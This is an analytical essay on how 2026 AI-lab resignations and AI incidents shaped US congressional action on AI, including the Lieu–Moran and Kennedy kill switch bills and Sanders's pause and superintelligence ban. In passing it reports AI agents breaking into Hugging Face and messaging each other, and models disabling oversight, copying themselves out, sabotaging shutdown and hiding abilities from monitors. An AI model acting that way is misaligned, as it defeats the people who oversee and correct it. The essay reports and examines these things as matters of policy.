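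On 17 September 2024, four months after Leike explained his resignation, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four insiders: Helen Toner; William Saunders; Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Leike did not testify, but Saunders had worked on his team.

Saunders told the senators that companies will need new alignment methods once a model can manipulate the people who judge it or hide what it is doing. He said the team looking for such methods no longer existed, and that its leaders had left after struggling to get resources. Half the early news reports on Leike's departure had left out that struggle. Toner drew on her time on OpenAI's board to argue that a company's internal controls are fragile when a lot of money is at stake. She recommended outside audits, transparency rules and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

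Whistleblower protection has gone furthest, reaching a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill probably did not originate with the hearing, because Grassley had already pressed OpenAI about its contracts in August 2024. Congress has also protected whistleblowers in banking and other industries for years, so its staff had laws to copy, but they had no such model for a rule on how much alignment research a company must do before it trains a stronger system. Of the four questions that divide insiders, the bill addresses only who should be able to stop a project, and only by making it safer for employees to tell someone who might stop it.

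### A kill switch that came before the alarm

Three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Representative Ted Lieu of California was promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, nearly seven weeks before the resignation, though a reader could easily have taken the bill for a response to Coxon.

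Several reporters linked the kill switch bill to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) described the rogue agent as "sparking calls" for such a switch. Rep. Ted Lieu encouraged the connection by citing the break-in in his office's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). He also cited the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, and a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported the idea of a kill switch.

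The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in therefore can't have given the sponsors the idea, although it came at a good time for their announcement. The Anthropic episode may have come early enough to influence them.

Under the draft, developers would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a serious incident had occurred. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. The rules would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

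It is doubtful that these provisions would have covered the break-in. The draft excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to find a system's weaknesses), and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could answer that a test stops being structured once the model leaves the test environment, since the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The draft is also aimed at technology that companies offer to customers, and one of the models was an unreleased prototype. None of the bill's limits would stop a company from using an unreleased model to do AI research, which is where people who fear recursive self-improvement expect the danger to begin.

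The definitions do reflect the alignment argument. An incident would include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities or intentions from a monitor, or obtaining its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, without permission. No news story about a resignation had gone into this much detail. In the press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute describes tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The ideas probably came from safety research, perhaps through groups like his, though neither document records who wrote the definitions.

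Five advocacy groups endorsed the bill for different reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers with good controls would ship sooner. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, called the bill a first step and wanted more work on extinction risk. The bill, like the open letter that lab staff signed that month, gave people who disagree about racing something they could all support.

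ControlAI also supplied the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that gives voters a script for calling their representatives. According to the page, the bill would require companies to submit systems for mandatory testing before deployment. The posted draft contains no such rule, and Lieu's summary doesn't mention one. If the bill was introduced unchanged, some callers have been asking Congress for a protection the bill wouldn't provide.

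### What Sanders cited, and when

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, cited Coxon more directly than anyone else in Congress. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, he invited fellow senators to a private briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" and pointed them to what Coxon had written. The experts due to speak were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

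The resignation was certainly used, but Sanders had taken up the subject before it. In April 2026 he held a panel with American and Chinese computer scientists, where he quoted the 2023 statement on extinction and complained that the Senate had not seriously discussed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*.

On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg asking them to pause AI development. He opens by saying that there is a new story almost every day about companies losing control of AI. He also cites the break-ins, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of the CIA, the companies' own safety policies and the letter from lab staff.

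Lab staff had asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research. Sanders wrote that they had called for "a pause button", and he quoted their fear that progress would outrun people's ability to control it without mentioning that they expected automation to cause this. TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* then repeated CNN's mistake from July, reporting that the employees wanted an international effort to slow development.

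Sanders also warned that AI had created new viruses and that such work could lead to bioweapons. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* added two details he left out: the viruses came from scientists at Stanford University, and they infected bacterial cells. The technique may become dangerous, but a virus that attacks bacteria is quite different from one that kills tens of millions of people.

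Sanders used the companies' policies more carefully, quoting them closely. All three had promised to stop or delay if their models became too dangerous to handle safely. He said this point had arrived, and cited the CIA director's comparison of AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". The remark is striking and comes from a well-informed official, but it doesn't measure any model against a company's threshold.

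On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, quotes messages that OpenAI's escaped agents sent each other, such as "We should obey collective", and credits unnamed investigators with finding them. The technical investigation reached the office almost intact, though the office chose the eeriest lines to quote.

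When the two men unveiled the bill on 23 September, PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described a ban and a new federal agency, and Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reported prison sentences of up to 20 years. All three measures were in the 3 September announcement, five days before Coxon posted anything. On these dates, Sanders can't have got his pause from Coxon, who suggested a similar-sounding temporary ban on improving models.

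Common Dreams called the private briefing a "hearing", which would normally mean a public session with a transcript. A private briefing has no transcript, so nobody outside the room can check what the senators learned about alignment or self-improvement, or whether anyone presented the opposing case.

Nobody outside a private briefing can check what senators learned about alignment or self-improvement, or whether anyone presented the opposing case.

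### The week in Congress

Dozens of lawmakers, most of them Democrats, called for action in the days after Coxon's posts. Solender reported that House Republican leaders showed no urgency and that the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

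In the documents, Coxon appears in statements, posts and an invitation, while lawmakers drafting or investigating something mostly relied on the break-ins. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face and the company's response, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Some reporters overstated the resignation's influence on lawmakers. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited it with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one piece of legislation, which years of hearings had failed to do. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on a bill, but two days earlier Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) had described it as already in progress, with AI companies and advocacy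 groups commenting on the draft. Coxon's resignation may have sped up their work. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which come from people misusing AI, whereas Coxon had warned about loss of control.

On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a different kill switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can stop. Rand Paul of Kentucky stopped it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) and other articles reported that the Senate had blocked the bill, though there was no vote and only Paul had objected.

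Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*, relays a news agency's report that Kennedy told the Senate recursive self-improvement could, at worst, let a model act beyond human control. So the question insiders argue about most reached the Senate floor by name. Kennedy's remedy had little to do with that risk. It would put a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. A company that relied on a model to speed up its research, with rivals close behind, would have strong reason not to use the switch.

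Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) put the quarrel and "Terminator" fears in its headline. Only the story itself explains that Paul objected to the procedure. He thought it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a day without hearing from the people in it. The story doesn't make clear what he thought of the switch.

### Sacks and the question of motive

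David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, responded to the September alarm by discussing who was behind it. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". He had some basis for the word, since the Journal's interview and the first posts were evidently timed to appear together, but the timing does not affect what Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed.

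He had been making the same argument for a year, since before the break-ins, so they can't have influenced it much. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A month later he blamed public distrust of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025).

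Sacks also repeated his point that companies can slow down without the government's permission, and Bolt (2026) reported it approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Sacks at least answers the question of who should stop a project, namely the people running it.

### What is left of the four questions

| Document or statement | Sources cited | Self-improvement | Alignment | Racing | Who may stop a project |
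|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran's bill and press release, July | Two incidents, a poll | Absent | Signs of lost control, in detail | Absent | Homeland Security |
| Sanders's letter, August | News in general, incidents, lab staff, Bengio, company policies | Its effects only | Companies are losing control | Condemned | The companies, or else the Senate |
| Sanders and Casar's announcement, September | Incidents, agents' messages, company pledges | Absent | Companies do not understand their models | Condemned, with a call for treaties | A new federal agency |
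| Kennedy's floor request, September | None in the news reports | Named | A model might escape control | Absent from the news reports | The companies |

The question of who may stop a project reaches lawmakers, because a bill has to give that power to somebody. Alignment reaches them as a list of things that have gone wrong. The dispute over whether today's methods will keep working on stronger models does not reach them, and neither do the views of researchers such as Nathan Lambert who think self-improvement will be slow. Lawmakers hear the companies accused of racing but not the reason company staff give for it, though Sanders's call for treaties partly addresses that reason.

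Leaving out the disagreement over when AI will automate research is partly ordinary legislative practice. Sponsors don't need to settle that question before requiring an off switch, and a press release isn't expected to cover the debate. The omission matters more for the pause, because its length and cost depend on how fast AI would otherwise improve itself.

### Where members of Congress learn about AI

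No published survey appears to have asked members of Congress or their staff where they learned about disputes inside AI companies, but research on other subjects gives some idea. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), the political scientists Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior staff and compared their guesses about voters' opinions with polls. Staff were often badly wrong, and those who relied most on business and conservative groups were further off. If contact with lobbyists can distort what an office believes about its own voters, it can presumably affect what the office believes about a technology hardly anyone there has studied.

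Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. The anonymous Democrat in Solender's report supported a special committee on AI partly because the member thought it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn the subject when a committee could do that work. This is one person's remark, but it frankly describes how a busy office treats expertise.

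Much of the expert advice lawmakers get comes from people with an interest in the result. Three years before the September alarm, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought in technology chief executives to help sketch a plan for AI, according to Fox News. Gold reported that AI companies and campaigners gave feedback to staff on a draft that the public couldn't read. The same week, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress in a post to pass something before it adjourned.

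Government testers are less partial. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff can see how a model behaves without waiting for someone to resign, but they depend on the companies for access. Independent investigators such as Cotra have lately had more visible influence, since the agents' messages from an investigation appeared in a senator's press release within weeks.

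Journalists probably influence lawmakers most at the beginning. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). News can provide that moment, but by then lobbyists, campaigners and committee staff usually have a text ready, as Lieu did.

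Lawmakers also influence news coverage. Sanders gave his August letter to a reporter first, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), and Politico based *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) on bill text that its reporters saw before anyone else. A member of Congress who later cites the resulting coverage as a sign of public concern is partly citing a colleague's publicity efforts.

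### Legal detail and personalities

Some reporters focused on the terms of Lieu's bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentioned the Homeland Security power directly under its headline. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer explained what the bill would mean for companies and their suppliers.

A reader can learn more about one of the insiders' disputes from the details of the two kill switch bills, Lieu's and Kennedy's, than from most of the September coverage. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, were large enough for both bills to apply, and its latest model began hiding its activity from the monitors. Under Lieu's draft, Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Larkfield could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking would not suspend the order. Under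 Kennedy's bill, Larkfield would decide for itself whether to use the kill switch.

Which arrangement is better depends partly on who is right about alignment. If dangerous failures show up early and in mild forms, the company can probably correct them itself, and Kennedy's version spares it a careless or politically motivated order. If there may be no chance to recover from the first serious failure, waiting for a company with close rivals to act is much riskier. Reporters could have asked people inside the labs which arrangement they preferred.

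The Washington Examiner's guide, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), presented Donald Trump as "setting himself up for war with industry leaders and Congress". Trump's opinion matters because he can veto a bill, but a reader who knows only who opposes whom can't tell whether that bill is a strong one. Legal reporting isn't always clear either. *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* (Yona), published on a legal website, began with the Terminator films before explaining which statute Lieu wanted to amend.

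### What a citation can prove

Sanders's invitation proves that he or his staff read Coxon's post and thought it would persuade colleagues. It doesn't prove that Coxon persuaded Sanders, who had already announced his bill, or show what would have happened if newspapers had covered the resignation differently, with Lambert's objections near the top or without the 100 million views.

With enough cases, researchers can sometimes separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of the event itself. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg looked at about 5,000 natural disasters. When other big stories, such as the Olympic Games, filled the news, disasters got less coverage and the US government was less likely to send relief. The Games don't affect how much damage an earthquake does, so the difference must come from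 the coverage.

Nobody can do this with resignations from AI companies, of which perhaps a dozen have been prominent. Mrinank Sharma's letter in February 2026 drew about a million views and nobody has traced a bill to it, but he named no policy and left before the break-ins. The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft might offer a small test. If versions from before and after 8 September become public, readers could check whether the senators changed any clause after Coxon's posts. They still couldn't tell why, because the senators might have been responding to the investigators' report on Hugging Face, which came out less than two weeks before Coxon resigned.
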